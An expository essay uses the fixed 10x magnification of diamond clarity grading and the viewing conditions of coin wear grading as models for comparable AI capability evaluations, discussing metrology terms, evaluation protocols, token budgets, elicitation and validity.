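# Fixed viewing conditions in diamond and coin grading as a model for comparable AI capability evaluations

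## What does a grade depend on besides the thing graded?

A diamond's or coin's grade depends partly on the object and partly on how it is examined. Trained graders place each object on a scale of quality by looking at it under agreed conditions. Diamond graders judge clarity, a stone's freedom from flaws, at ten times magnification. Coin graders judge wear and surface quality with limited magnification and the lighting customary in their trade. A buyer in another city can then use the grades to compare two stones without seeing either. People who test artificial intelligence want their scores to allow similar comparisons. Developers, governments and independent testers give AI models sets of tasks and publish how well the models did, and readers compare results from different testers, models and dates. The analogy with grading fails in places, but an AI score also depends on both the model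 and the way it is tested.

A grader who examines a diamond through a 10x loupe, a small hand lens, may find nothing, while someone who puts the same stone under a microscope at 40x finds three tiny crystals. Neither has made a mistake. The Gemological Institute of America (GIA), whose clarity scale has 11 grades, settles which result counts by specifying the magnification in its definition. GIA's *4Cs Clarity* defines a diamond as Flawless if a skilled grader using 10x magnification can see no inclusions or blemishes. An inclusion is an internal feature, such as a crystal or fracture, or one that reaches the surface from inside; a blemish is a mark on the surface only. *Flawless (FL) and Internally Flawless (IF) Clarity Grades*, a page by the jeweller Good Old Gold, says that if a stone is clean at 10x and a minute imperfection appears at higher power, "legally, the flaws don't exist".

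A grade of "Flawless" therefore depends on how a stone is examined as well as on the stone itself. GIA's definition specifies a magnification and a kind of observer, and changing either could change the grade. Limiting the magnification makes the grade more useful, because with a strong enough microscope graders would presumably find something in nearly every diamond, and a top grade that almost no stone could earn would be of little use for sorting them. If the trade had chosen 20x instead of 10x, some stones that are now Flawless would have a lower grade without any change in the stones themselves.

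### Terms from the science of measurement

Metrologists, who study measurement, have a vocabulary for this, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, JCGM (2012), publishes as the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*. Its replacement was still a third committee draft, according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026). The minutes also report that after a November 2025 workshop on AI, one of the committee's working groups saw a need for terms that both metrologists and AI researchers recognise. Some of the current terms fit grading and AI testing well, and others need slight adaptation.

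Arithmetic can correct some measurements for the conditions under which they were made. JCGM gives the example of a steel rod measured at 23 °C when the measurer wants its length at 20 °C, which a correction can recover. No formula converts a 40x view of a diamond into a 10x clarity grade, so somebody has to look at 10x. Clarity is closer to what JCGM calls an ordinal quantity, which is defined by a conventional procedure and can be used for ranking but not for arithmetic. JCGM's examples include the octane number of petrol and abdominal pain on a scale from zero to five. Differences and ratios between such values have no physical meaning, so a grader can rank one diamond above another in clarity but cannot meaningfully call it twice as clear.

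A *protocol* is the full set of conditions and steps under which people inspect or test something. For a diamond it takes in the lens, the light, the order of work and the rules for weighing one large inclusion against several small ones. JCGM's nearest term is "measurement procedure", a description that usually has enough detail for an operator to perform the measurement and that includes any calculation leading to the result. For AI, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "evaluation protocol" in nearly the same sense, for all the procedures that testers carry out, from the choice of test items to the scoring of answers. (The Network has ten members, among them Japan, Kenya, the European Union and the United States.)

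No protocol is complete. GIA's definition of Flawless, for example, requires a "skilled grader" but leaves the level of skill undefined. JCGM calls the uncertainty from such gaps "definitional uncertainty" and notes that it sets a practical minimum on measurement uncertainty, which more careful measurement cannot reduce.

Two grades or scores are *comparable* when a reader can take a difference between them as a difference between the things graded. If one laboratory grades at 10x and another at 20x, a gap between their grades may come from the stones or from the lenses, and the reader cannot tell which. JCGM defines comparability more narrowly, counting two results as comparable when both trace back, through a documented chain of calibrations, to the same reference. The distance from the Earth to the Moon and the distance from Paris to London are comparable in this sense because both trace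 back to the metre. Diamond clarity has no reference unit like the metre, so the comparability of its grades depends in large part on the protocol and the people trained in it. Even comparable results can be so close that measurement uncertainty would account for the difference between them.

*Repeatability* is agreement between results when the same grader repeats the same procedure on the same object. JCGM also requires the same measuring system, operating conditions and location, with the repeats made within a short time. Repeatability is harder to test with human graders, because a grader who recognises a stone may remember its grade. *Reproducibility* is agreement between results on the same object when the grader, place or equipment changes. JCGM allows even the procedure to differ, and asks for a statement, as far as practical, of what changed and what did not. This statement matters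 because "reproducible" may mean that a colleague at the next bench reached the same grade or that a rival laboratory on another continent did, and the rival's agreement is much better evidence.

A grader who is always one step too generous will be perfectly repeatable. JCGM calls this a systematic error, one that stays constant or varies predictably across repeats. Repetition alone will never expose it, and comparing graders within a laboratory won't either if they all share the error.

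That leaves *validity*, the degree to which a grade or score measures what its users take it to measure. Agreement does not guarantee it. In an invented example, a buyer who cares only about how clean a ring diamond looks to the naked eye is choosing between a stone graded VS1 ("very slightly included") and one with the lower grade SI2 ("slightly included"). Ten graders examine both stones at 10x on Monday and again on Friday, and every grader gives the same two grades both times, so repeatability and reproducibility are perfect. Yet *Diamond Clarity Refers to the Absence of Inclusions and Blemishes*, another jeweller's page, from Mouawad, says that a VS1 and an SI2 diamond may look exactly the same to the naked eye. A buyer who assumes that the higher grade means a visibly cleaner stone could therefore pay more for a difference they cannot see. The trade calls a stone that looks clean to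 the naked eye "eye clean", but GIA does not use the term.

The ten graders' grades are a sound record of what a trained person sees at 10x, and Mouawad itself regards the two stones as quite different in overall quality. But the grades are poor evidence on the buyer's question, and adding an eleventh grader would not improve them. A grade can be valid for one use and not for another. JCGM's closest entry, "validation", illustrates this with an example from chemistry. A laboratory that ordinarily measures nitrogen in water may also validate its procedure for human serum, but this takes a separate step because success with water does not show that the procedure works for serum.

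AI testers use "validity" in two senses. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses "construct validity" for whether an evaluation measures the intended concept, and "external validity" for whether test results carry over to the real world. The ring buyer's problem could be of either kind. Regulators now use these terms too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity and reproducibility.

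### The parts of an AI capability evaluation

A *capability evaluation* is a set of tasks that testers give to an AI model to measure what it can do. A published set is often called a benchmark. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the elements of such an evaluation. Besides the task and the model, these include the model's settings, tools and computing limits, the wording of the input, whoever or whatever judges the output, and the formula that turns judgements into a number.

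McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six language models on several benchmarks. One was FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level mathematics problems, from which they used 12 as *tasks*. The model received each problem in a *prompt*, the text that sets out the task and any instructions. It worked inside a *scaffold*, software that gives a model tools, manages its memory and runs it in a loop, acting on what the model writes and returning the result for it to read before it continues. The *tools* were a command line, the programming language Python and a way to submit an answer as code. Whenever the accumulated text passed 130,000 tokens (word fragments), the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model.

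Without a limit, such a loop could run for a very long time, so testers set a *token budget*, the most text, counted in tokens, that a model may read and write on a task. McFadyen and colleagues allowed ten million tokens per run on FrontierMath. They also had to set the *number of attempts*, which can mean either the number of independent runs at a problem or the number of answers a model may submit within a run. They gave each model five runs at every problem and allowed up to 999 submissions per run. In one version of the experiment, they told the model after each submission whether the answer was right, and in the other they told it only that the answer had been saved.

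The *scorer* was a program that ran the submitted code and checked it against a reference solution. Not every benchmark can be scored this way. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, the same researchers had another language model judge the answers. Such a judge also needs checking, and the International Network recommends comparing its judgments with human ones on a representative sample. On FrontierMath, each run counted as a success or a failure. Each model had five runs on each of twelve problems in each version, and the *final score* is the average over those 60 runs.

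Often only that last number reaches the public. A score of 50% on FrontierMath depends on everything described in the previous three paragraphs, though it looks like a fact about the model alone, just as "Flawless" looks like a fact about the stone alone. For instance, the budget of ten million tokens was ten times the publicly reported limit for this benchmark, and larger budgets raised scores on several of the benchmarks in the study. McFadyen and colleagues warn that, outside cybersecurity, their scores are not directly comparable with published ones, because they used larger budgets and subsets of the tasks. AI testers also have no equivalent of the 10x loupe, a condition that the whole diamond trade takes for granted. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments from the American standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices in the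 field as "only beginning to emerge".

Repeatability is a problem here too, though for a different reason than with human graders. A model given the same problem twice may answer differently. Testers can lower the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, but the International Network notes that answers still vary at temperature zero, for example because of how the company serving the model groups requests together. It therefore advises several trials per item.

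Unlike a loupe, which only changes what the grader sees, a token budget or a set of tools changes what the model does. A model with a larger token budget may write a proof that it would otherwise never have written, so the test conditions partly create what the scorer inspects. AI testers therefore adjust prompts, tools and settings so that a model shows the ability it has, a task they call *elicitation*. This has hardly any counterpart in gem grading, where the nearest thing is perhaps cleaning the stone first. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) values elicitation as a protection against underestimating what people could use a model to do, and admits that it is "part science, part craft".

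The International Network defines the aim of elicitation as a level of performance that suits the purpose of the evaluation, which may be to measure performance in everyday use rather than at the model's limit. If a tester keeps rewording a prompt until the model does well on particular questions, and then reports the score on those same questions, the score partly reflects the rewording. The Network counts this among the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation and tells testers to hold back a separate set of questions for the final score.

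McFadyen and colleagues point out that even under a shared framework, a weak result may reflect either a real limit of the model or a protocol that failed to bring out what it could do. A tester who gives every model the same prompt, tools and budget removes one source of unfairness but may introduce another. Diamond and coin graders have long faced a version of this trade-off. Like AI testers, they have to ask what they must hold fixed so that a difference between two grades reflects a difference between the things graded, and what they miss by holding it fixed.

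## How does inspection at 10x magnification produce a diamond's clarity grade?

Diamond dealers described clarity for centuries before they agreed on what their terms meant. Merchants in the 1500s already sold stones as "without flaws" or "with imperfections". According to GIA's short history *Diamond Quality*, the carat, a unit of weight, is the only old quality term that has kept a consistent meaning since then. Later dealers made finer distinctions. *Objective Diamond Clarity Grading* (Cowing, 2014) cites a 1916 book by F. B. Wade whose terms resemble modern grades, including "v. v. s., or very very slight", "slightly imperfect" and "imperfect". But dealers used VS and VVS without agreed definitions, as GIA's *The History of the 4Cs of Diamond Quality* (2017) notes, so one dealer's VVS could be another's VS.

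### Why ten times?

The American jewellery trade began to agree on a magnification before it had a grading scale. Robert Shipley, a former retail jeweller, founded GIA in 1931 to train other jewellers. In 1933 the industry still had no agreed standard for using 10x, according to the trade magazine JCK's history *The American Gem Society*. Until then, jewellers had borrowed their instruments from other fields, according to Rapaport, another trade publication. In 1934 GIA introduced a 10x loupe, the work of Shipley's son.

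Three years later Shipley appointed a committee on diamond terms at the first national meeting of the American Gem Society, a guild of jewellers who had taken GIA's courses. Within six months the Society was urging its members to say "flawless" instead of "perfect". The committee's chairman, H. Paul Juergens, explained that a flawless stone was free of faults "under skilled observation in normal, natural or artificial light with a 10x loupe". The loupe had to be corrected for chromatic and spherical aberration, the coloured fringes and blur that a simple lens produces. The Society also banned looser terms, including "commercially perfect" and "eye clean".

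JCK's history gives no reason for choosing 10x, but it was probably a workable compromise that the committee already had. One likely reason is that stronger loupes, at 20x and 30x, need lenses so small that they are not much use, according to YourGemologist's *Study of the Jeweler's Loupe*. Another is that everyone on the committee was an officer or student of GIA, which already had its own 10x loupe. None of these accounts mentions a trial of which magnification sorted diamonds best. For comparing stones, the choice may not have mattered much, provided everyone used the same lens.

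The scale followed in 1953. According to JCK, Richard Liddicoat, Shipley's successor, began work on it in early 1952 as a teaching tool, and GIA first presented it in a one-week class in New York. GIA also issued its first grading reports in 1953. Liddicoat kept the clarity grades dealers already used but doubled the number below flawless, because there were too few to fit the market. GIA later adjusted the scale, which now has 11 grades. The number of grades therefore reflects what dealers needed for buying and selling as well as what graders could tell apart.

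GIA no longer uses this scale for colourless and near-colourless laboratory-grown diamonds. Most of them fall within a narrow range of colour and clarity, so GIA now sorts them into two categories, Premium and Standard. A Premium stone needs a clarity of VVS or better, a Standard one at least VS, and both must also meet requirements for colour and finish. An eleven-grade scale does little to distinguish stones when nearly all of them fall in the top few grades, and an AI benchmark has the same problem when nearly every model scores close to full marks.

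### The 11 grades and the federal rule

The definitions below come from GIA's course and laboratory manuals, as reported by Cowing. They all assume a skilled grader, a corrected 10x lens and effective lighting.

| Grade | What the grader sees at 10x |
|---|---|
| Flawless (FL) | No inclusions or blemishes |
| Internally Flawless (IF) | No inclusions, and only insignificant blemishes |
| Very Very Slightly Included (VVS1) | Minute inclusions, extremely difficult to see |
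| VVS2 | Minute inclusions, very difficult to see |
| Very Slightly Included (VS1) | Minor inclusions, difficult to see |
| VS2 | Minor inclusions, somewhat easy to see |
| Slightly Included (SI1) | Noticeable inclusions, easy to see |
| SI2 | Noticeable inclusions, very easy to see |
| Included (I1, I2, I3) | Obvious inclusions, also visible face-up to the naked eye; at I3 they severely dull the stone and may make it less durable |

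The definitions of the grades from VVS1 to SI2 depend on how hard an inclusion is to see, so they describe the grader's experience as much as the stone. A beginner can't know what an expert finds "somewhat easy". GIA's 1994 course, which Cowing quotes, says that nobody can precisely describe any grade except Flawless. It compares grading to appraising a painting and tells students that with practice they will know the grade by "a sort of educated gut instinct". Such definitions allow considerable room for what JCGM calls definitional uncertainty, because two graders can use the same lens, see the same crystal and still disagree about whether it was difficult or somewhat easy to find.

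Flawless is easier to write into a rule than the other grades because it depends on whether the grader can see any imperfection at all. Under the Federal Trade Commission's *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018), it is unfair or deceptive to call a diamond "flawless" if a person skilled in diamond grading can see imperfections of any sort "under a corrected magnifier at 10-power, with adequate illumination". A diamond sold as "perfect" must pass the same test and also not be of inferior colour or make.

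Of the rule's four conditions, only the magnification is a number. The rule leaves the trade to decide what counts as "adequate" and "skilled". The guides are also not binding, so to act against a seller, the Commission has to prove that the particular claim was unfair or deceptive under the general law on trade practices. The guides also say that a seller who states a grade should disclose which grading system it comes from, which bears directly on whether grades can be compared.

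Gemlab's *Definitions of Clarity Grades* lists features that do not disqualify a diamond from the Flawless grade, including an extra facet on the underside that a viewer cannot see from above. A "natural", a patch of the original crystal's surface, is also allowed if it stays within the girdle, the stone's outer rim, and does not thicken or distort it. Graders may see these features clearly at 10x but have agreed not to count them, so the grade depends on a list of exemptions as well as on magnification.

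### From the first look to the final grade

According to GIA, when a stone arrives at its laboratory, staff remove or conceal every reference to the owner and give the stone a bar-coded number. The graders' software also hides the client's name. After staff have weighed, measured and screened the stone, a first grader examines it at 10x under standard viewing conditions, gives an opinion on its clarity, then plots its inclusions and blemishes on a diagram of a stone with the same shape and facet style. Other graders examine it in turn. Between steps, the stone returns to a central inventory department, which distributes stones to graders at random. This makes it hard for a client to reach a favourite grader or for a grader to favour a client.

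The number of people who grade a stone depends on its weight, its quality and how closely their opinions agree. More experienced gemologists may review the earlier results and add their own opinions, and the grade becomes final when there are "sufficient agreeing opinions". GIA does not state how many opinions are sufficient. The buyer sees a single clarity grade, whether the graders agreed at once or a senior colleague had to resolve a disagreement.

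It is also unclear how independent the later opinions are. GIA states that colour graders cannot see the opinions others have already entered, but it gives no such assurance for clarity. Although its current guide describes several gemologists judging each stone's clarity independently, according to its longer account senior staff can look through all the previous grading information first. A gemologist who has just read that two colleagues chose VS1 may lean towards VS1, which would make the third vote weaker evidence than one given blind.

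Graders also use magnifications above 10x. At GIA they go up to 50x to detect treatments, such as laser drilling or fracture filling, and to study inclusions for signs that a stone grew in a laboratory. According to *AGSL Diamond Clarity Grading*, a page by the retailer Whiteflash, graders at the American Gem Society's laboratory first looked at the stone face-up through a 10x loupe, then used a microscope to find inclusions that were hard to make out at 10x, and returned to 10x for the final grade. The De Beers Institute of Diamonds similarly uses a microscope for plotting and then a 10x loupe for grading.

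The federal rule does not specify the order of these steps, but the order could affect the result. A grader who has found a crystal at 40x knows where to look for it at 10x, and people can often see a faint object once they know where it is. A grader who used only a loupe might therefore call a stone Flawless while one who used a microscope first might not, even though both made the final decision at 10x.

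Lighting also affects what graders see. Cowing describes graders plotting a stone under *darkfield* illumination, in which light enters from the side against a dark background and makes the inclusions shine. They decide the final grade with the stone face-up under overhead light, usually using a 10x loupe and a small fluorescent tube attached to the microscope. Overhead light is closer to how people ordinarily see a diamond. It tends to make medium-contrast inclusions less distinct, as in one of Cowing's examples, a 0.90-carat VS2 stone with an arrowhead-shaped feather (a small fracture). But in a 0.74-carat SI2 stone, overhead light shows reflections of several feathers that are not apparent in darkfield.

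The published definitions specify lighting less strictly than Cowing's account does. They allow darkfield lighting with a microscope or diffused light from the side with a loupe, and GIA's current guide lists five kinds of lighting without specifying which one graders use for the final grade. The magnification is published, but graders seem to learn which light to use from other graders during training, and that choice could change a borderline stone's grade.

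With the stone face-up, the grader weighs five factors. The *size* of the inclusions and their *contrast* with the surrounding diamond largely determine whether they are visible. *Number* matters when several inclusions are about equally prominent, and three or four similar ones are likely to lower the grade by one step. *Position* matters because an inclusion under the table, the large flat facet on top, is easier to notice than one near the girdle. A deep inclusion under the table may also reflect in the facets and appear several times, and GIA in its early teaching told graders to take off a whole grade for many reflections. *Nature* covers whether a feature is internal or external and whether it puts the stone at risk, though most features do not.

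In most stones, the largest inclusion, or a few of similar size, determines the grade. Graders call these inclusions "grade-makers". Gemlab's advice on combining the five factors is "Summarize the factors; do not try to analyze them separately."

### Cowing's attempt to measure clarity

Cowing, who runs a gem laboratory in Maryland, did try to analyse them separately. He wanted a method of measurement that would give the same grades as experienced graders, so that grading would become more consistent between laboratories and within each one. Others had begun measuring inclusions in the 1970s. Roy Huddlestone, at a laboratory in London, compared them with a set of numbered circles of increasing size. Kazumi Okuda built similar circles into a grading microscope and in 1978 published a table for converting an inclusion's size into a grade.

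Each of Okuda's circles is twice as wide as the one before. The circle numbered 1 is 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, number 2 is 20, and so on up to number 10, which is 5,120. The grader finds the numbers for an inclusion's length and width and adds them. Because the numbers are logarithms, adding them is equivalent to multiplying length by width, so the sum represents the inclusion's approximate area. Cowing argues that graders should measure area because inclusions with the same area and contrast are about equally noticeable whatever their shape.

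Cowing converts sizes with a continuous graph and does not write out a formula, but one can be reconstructed from Okuda's table. For an inclusion of length *L* and width *W* in micrometres,

score ≈ 2 + log₂(*LW* / 100).

The formula comes within about 0.3 of a point of the scores in Cowing's worked examples. Each grade covers two points, with VVS1 starting at 2, VVS2 at 4, VS1 at 6, VS2 at 8, SI1 at 10, SI2 at 12, I1 at 14 and I2 at 16. A two-point increase corresponds to four times the area, or twice the length and twice the width. A square inclusion of ordinary contrast in the middle of the stone would enter VVS1 at 10 micrometres across, VS1 at 40, SI1 at 160 and I1 at 640.

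Nobody designed the scale to double this way. Cowing thinks the pattern arose as trade terms evolved gradually before GIA formalised them, and that it reflects how people perceive differences in noticeability. The doubling also makes the lower grades very wide. An inclusion near the bottom of SI2 can have almost four times the area of a similar one near the top. In 1992 Tom Tashey, who then owned a laboratory in Los Angeles, introduced an SI3 grade to fill the gap above I1, but GIA does not recognise it, and laboratories have extended it to stones that GIA would grade I1.

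One of Cowing's examples is a 1.20-carat stone with a single crystal under the table. He measures the crystal at 90 by 42 micrometres. On his graph, 90 micrometres gives 4.2 and 42 gives 3.1, for a total of 7.3 (the formula gives 7.24). The crystal has ordinary contrast and lies where it is easiest to see, so the score needs no adjustment. A score between 6 and 8 corresponds to VS1, which is also the laboratory's grade.

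If the same crystal were black and stood out sharply under overhead light, Cowing's rules would add up to two points for contrast. The full two points would raise the score to 9.3 and lower the grade to VS2. Four crystals like the original would have the same effect, because their combined area is four times as large. An inclusion's position can improve the grade. A 0.92-carat diamond in Cowing's collection of photographs has one pinpoint, 24 micrometres across, which scores 4.6 and would make the stone a VVS2. Cowing takes off one point because the pinpoint lies near the girdle, and the resulting 3.6 makes the stone a VVS1, which is again the laboratory's grade.

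Cowing measures inclusions at 32x to 45x, to within about 10 micrometres. That is accurate enough for the crystal in the first example. If both of its dimensions were measured 10 micrometres too large or too small, the score would lie between about 6.7 and 7.7, and the grade would still be VS1. For the 24-micrometre pinpoint, the same error could put the score anywhere from about 3.0 to 5.5 before any adjustment, a range that covers most of two grades. Cowing recommends measuring such small inclusions from an enlarged photograph.

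Measuring at 40x gives a more exact size, but the grade still depends on the 10x convention because the boundaries between grades come from graders' past decisions at 10x. Cowing also based his adjustments for position on what he observed of GIA's practice. His method models trained judgement, so it cannot by itself show whether that judgement puts the boundaries in sensible places.

### How well the method matches the laboratories

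Cowing tested the method on more than 100 diamonds, which he describes as randomly selected, from the inventory of Good Old Gold, the jeweller mentioned earlier. The stones weighed from a third of a carat to six carats, and their grades ran from VVS1 to I2. He took measurements from the jeweller's photographs and compared his grades with those of GIA or the American Gem Society's laboratory. The grades matched for over 90% of the stones, and almost always when a stone lay in the middle half of its grade.

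This is good evidence that a few measurable properties account for most of what graders do. In Cowing's examples, the size of the inclusion largely determines the grade, and the other properties adjust it by half a grade or one grade. The size of the diamond matters little. When Cowing pasted the same VS2-size crystal into images of a stone scaled to a third of a carat, one carat and six carats, he judged that the stone would get the same grade at all three sizes.

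The test provides less evidence about whether the method would make grading more consistent. Cowing did the grading himself, and he reports no blinding, though the jeweller's listings commonly included the laboratory's report and the photographs pointed out the grade-making inclusions. His rules leave room for choice, and a grader who knows the laboratory's grade may choose a score to match it, even without meaning to. For example, the inclusions in the 0.74-carat stone with the reflecting feathers score 13.2, which low contrast reduces to 12.2. Cowing then adds one to two points for the reflections, so the final score could be anywhere from 13.2 to 14.2, a range that crosses the boundary between SI2 and I1. The laboratory had graded the stone SI2, and he suggests that the reflections were probably not very noticeable to the grader.

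Agreement between one user and the laboratories cannot show whether two users of the method agree with each other more often than two graders working by eye, which is the improvement Cowing hopes for. A better test of this would have several people score the same stones without seeing the reports.

### The smallest visible inclusion

The boundary between IF and VVS1 depends on the smallest inclusion an experienced grader can see at 10x. Drawing on a 1978 book by Eric Bruton, Cowing puts this limit at about 5 micrometres for a white pinpoint that shines brightly against a dark background, and at 10 for a pinpoint of medium contrast. His scoring fits these limits. A medium-contrast pinpoint of 10 by 10 micrometres scores exactly 2, the start of VVS1. A 5 by 5 micrometre pinpoint scores 0 on the formula, and the full adjustment for high contrast raises its score to 2.

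The figures are also plausible given what the eye can see. Through a 10x lens, something 10 micrometres wide looks as large as a tenth of a millimetre does at reading distance, which is near the limit of good eyesight. At 20x, the smallest visible width would presumably halve. Since inclusions double in width from one grade to the next, a grader at 20x could see inclusions about one grade finer than at 10x, at least at the top of the scale.

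In practice, graders may miss inclusions well above the limit. Cowing describes a 1.55-carat VVS2 stone with five pinpoints. Only the largest, about 22 micrometres across, is visible at 10x, though two of the others measure 18 micrometres. He still counts all five towards the grade, which is hard to reconcile with a scale based on what a grader can see at 10x. A laboratory could avoid this by setting a minimum size in micrometres, but its Flawless grade would then differ slightly from Flawless in the federal rule, which depends on what a skilled person sees.

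### Automated clarity grading

GIA had machines or software for the other three Cs (colour, cut and carat weight) before it turned to clarity. Reuven Veksler's *The History of GIA*, a diamond dealer's timeline, dates GIA's partnership with IBM on AI clarity grading to 2020. When GIA announced that it would begin using the technology, Tom Moses, its chief laboratory and research officer, called clarity "the last frontier" of automated diamond grading, National Jeweler reported. He said that clean stones, such as those graded VVS or VS, are fairly simple for a machine to grade. Stones with more inclusions are harder, he said, because the system has to identify several different inclusions and work out how much each one affects the stone.

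Moses's account fits Cowing's examples. Grading a lone crystal under the table takes two measurements and perhaps an adjustment, while grading a cluster of feathers that reflects in the facets requires judging how noticeable the feathers and their reflections are together. Software could make that judgement more consistently than people, since it does not tire and can regrade a stone with no memory of the first grading. But if it is trained on grades that people gave at 10x, it will also learn any bias those people shared.

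Automation has not replaced the loupe in clarity grading. According to GIA's current guide, which includes the new categories for laboratory-grown stones, several gemologists still judge the clarity of each natural diamond with a loupe and a microscope. The guide does not mention automated clarity grades. The De Beers Institute uses an instrument to scan each stone and assign its colour grade, but its graders still judge clarity by eye.

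## How is wear on a coin graded, and how far are the viewing conditions fixed?

Diamond graders look for features that are present in the stone, while coin graders assess wear, which is missing metal. They have to know what the design looked like when the coin left the mint and judge how much of it has gone. American graders express the result as a number from 1 to 70 on the Sheldon scale. These numbers began as prices, although they look like measurements of condition.

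### A price list that became a grading scale

Nineteenth-century dealers described coins as "Poor", "Good", "Fine" or "Uncirculated" without common definitions. "Fine" then meant only slightly circulated, according to the *Grading Guide for Early American Copper Coins* (2014), the handbook of Early American Coppers, a club for specialists in early cents and half cents. Today a Fine cent may have lost nearly half the detail in the portrait's hair.

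In 1949 William Sheldon published *Early American Cents*, in which he gave each grade a number that stood for relative value. The numbers matched the dollar prices of a common 1794 cent at the time, according to PCGS's *Part Three William Sheldons 70 point Scale 1949 Ms 65*, a short history by the Professional Coin Grading Service, one of the two largest commercial graders. A coin in the lowest grade was worth about $1, a Very Fine one $20 to $30, and one in Mint State, with no wear at all, $60 to $70. In its simplest form, Sheldon's rule for other varieties was

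price = basal value × grade,

where the basal value is the price of that variety in the lowest grade. A scarcer cent with a basal value of $5 would be worth $20 in Good (4) and $200 in Extremely Fine (40).

The rule failed within a few years because collectors increasingly wanted the best coins. According to PCGS, the finest 1794 cents were worth roughly 70 times as much as the worst in 1949, several hundred times as much by the 1970s, and several thousand times as much a quarter of a century later. Collectors kept Sheldon's numbers, but what had started as a ratio scale became an ordinal one, like clarity grades. Early American Coppers also considers his descriptions of the grades too ambiguous to tell one grade from the next.

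By 1977, grading abuses were reducing buyers' confidence in the trade. That year the American Numismatic Association, the largest organisation of American collectors, published official standards that defined the grades better and applied Sheldon's numbers to every series of US coins. Abe Kosoff compiled the standards and Kenneth Bressett supplied the descriptions, according to Greysheet's *Coin Collecting 202*. The first edition had only three Mint State grades, 60, 65 and 70. PCGS used all eleven numbers from 60 to 70 when it opened in February 1986, and the association's board adopted them that June, according to Collectors Key's *Coin Grading Guide*.

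The scale now has 30 unevenly spaced grades. Graders use 30 and 35 but not 32, and they use every whole number above 60. The American Numismatic Association's *Understanding Coin Grading Basics* attributes the finer divisions to intense trading in unworn coins, where minute differences in marks can mean huge differences in price. A 1942 half dollar graded 20 sells for little more than the value of its silver, while one graded 68 brought $9,600 at auction in August 2025, according to Collectors Key. The market also helped determine how finely diamond clarity is graded.

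### How a grader reads wear

A coin wears first on the highest parts of its design. A grader learns where these are for each type of coin and examines them first. The Morgan dollar, a silver coin with Liberty's head on the front and an eagle on the back, is a good type to learn on. The *Coin Grading Guide* from the Numismatic Guaranty Company (NGC), PCGS's main rival, calls it perhaps the easiest of all coins to grade when worn, because it is large and its broad, high border made it wear evenly.

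The table runs from heavily worn coins to unworn ones. Most of it comes from Coin Community's *Grading Morgan Dollars*. The row for About Uncirculated 58 (AU-58) uses the association's wording, as reproduced in *Almost Uncirculated 58*.

| Grade | Liberty's head | Eagle | Lustre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very Fine 20 | Two-thirds of the hair lines from forehead to ear show; ear well defined | Breast feathers worn | Not part of the definition |
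| Extremely Fine 40 | All hair lines strong; ear bold | All feathers plain; slight wear on breast and wing tips | Not part of the definition |
| About Uncirculated 50 | Slight trace of wear on shoulder and on hair left of forehead | Slight trace of wear on breast and top edges of wings | Not part of the definition |
| About Uncirculated 58 | Barest trace of wear, as on the hair above eye and ear or the upper fold of the cap | Barest trace of wear, as on the breast or tops of the legs | Nearly full |
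| Mint State 60 | No wear | No wear | Full, though scuffs or bag marks may mar it |

For grades up to Extremely Fine, the grader judges wear mainly by how much detail is left. Above that, nearly all the detail survives, so lustre is a better guide. When the dies strike a blank, the metal flows outwards and leaves microscopic lines on the surface. These lines reflect light as a bright band that sweeps around the coin as the grader turns it, which collectors call the cartwheel effect. Friction destroys the lines, starting on the high points. A coin is in Mint State if the band crosses it unbroken, and About Uncirculated if the band breaks only on the highest points of the design, such as hair and feathers.

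The step from AU-58 to Mint State 60 (MS-60) therefore depends on the kind of damage, not the amount. Coins get dented and scraped when they knock against each other in a mint bag, but graders do not count this damage as wear, and an MS-60 may be covered in it. The American Numismatic Association describes a typical MS-60 as "rather unattractive" and a typical AU-58 as well struck and appealing, so the higher-graded coin near this boundary is often the uglier one. The grade therefore has poor validity as a measure of beauty.

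A coin can also lack detail because it was weakly struck. If the dies do not press hard enough, the metal does not fill their deepest parts, which form the coin's highest points. Wear flattens the same points, so a grader who mistakes a weak strike for wear may grade an unworn coin as circulated. Graders can sometimes tell the two apart by comparing several high points. On the Buffalo nickel, for example, the bison's horn and front shoulder are often weakly struck. If they are flat but the cheek and braid on the other side are sharp, Collectors Key advises suspecting the strike.

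Dies also differ. For a Liberty Cap cent, struck from 1793 to 1796, to grade Very Fine 20, the association's standards suggest that 75% of the hair should show. PCGS suggests 30% to 70% for varieties from dies in higher relief and less than 50% for the others, as Early American Coppers reports from a 2008 guide by the numismatist Q. David Bowers. Two graders could agree that 60% of the hair was visible and still disagree about whether the coin qualified as Very Fine 20, and no choice of lamp or lens would settle the disagreement.

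### The lamp, the lens and the turning of the coin

The association recommends viewing conditions "for purposes of standardization". A collector quotes them from the seventh edition of its standards in a forum thread started by Insider (2020), *Quiz why is color important for authentication*. The coin should be about three feet from a 100-watt incandescent bulb, or suitably closer to a 50-watt one, and the magnifying glass should be between 3x and 7x. Fluorescent light "should not be used", because it comes from a diffuse source and can hide small defects.

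Other sources give similar but not identical advice. The table below includes Early American Coppers and three others: *Please try these grading tips at home*, a column by a professional grader (Fazzari, 2013); *Up Close and Personal*, from the association's magazine (Sanders, 2005); and the Royal Canadian Mint's *What's the score?* (2024).

| Source | Lamp | Distance from coin | Lens for grading |
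|---|---|---|---|
| The association's standards | 100-watt incandescent | About 3 feet | 3x to 7x |
| Early American Coppers | Point source, such as a 100-watt incandescent, in a dark room | 12 to 18 inches | 5x to 10x |
| Fazzari | 75- to 100-watt incandescent, in a dark room | Close; no figure | 5x to 7x for beginners |
| Sanders | 75- or 100-watt incandescent, or 1,200 to 1,600 lumens | No figure | 4x to 8x |
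| Royal Canadian Mint | Incandescent often preferred | About 12 inches | 5x or 8x |

A small lamp throws about nine times as much light on a coin from one foot away as from three feet. Yet none of these sources tells graders to adjust the grade for brightness, and the Royal Canadian Mint advises only viewing every coin under the same light. This helps one person grade consistently but does little to make two people's grades comparable if they use different lamps.

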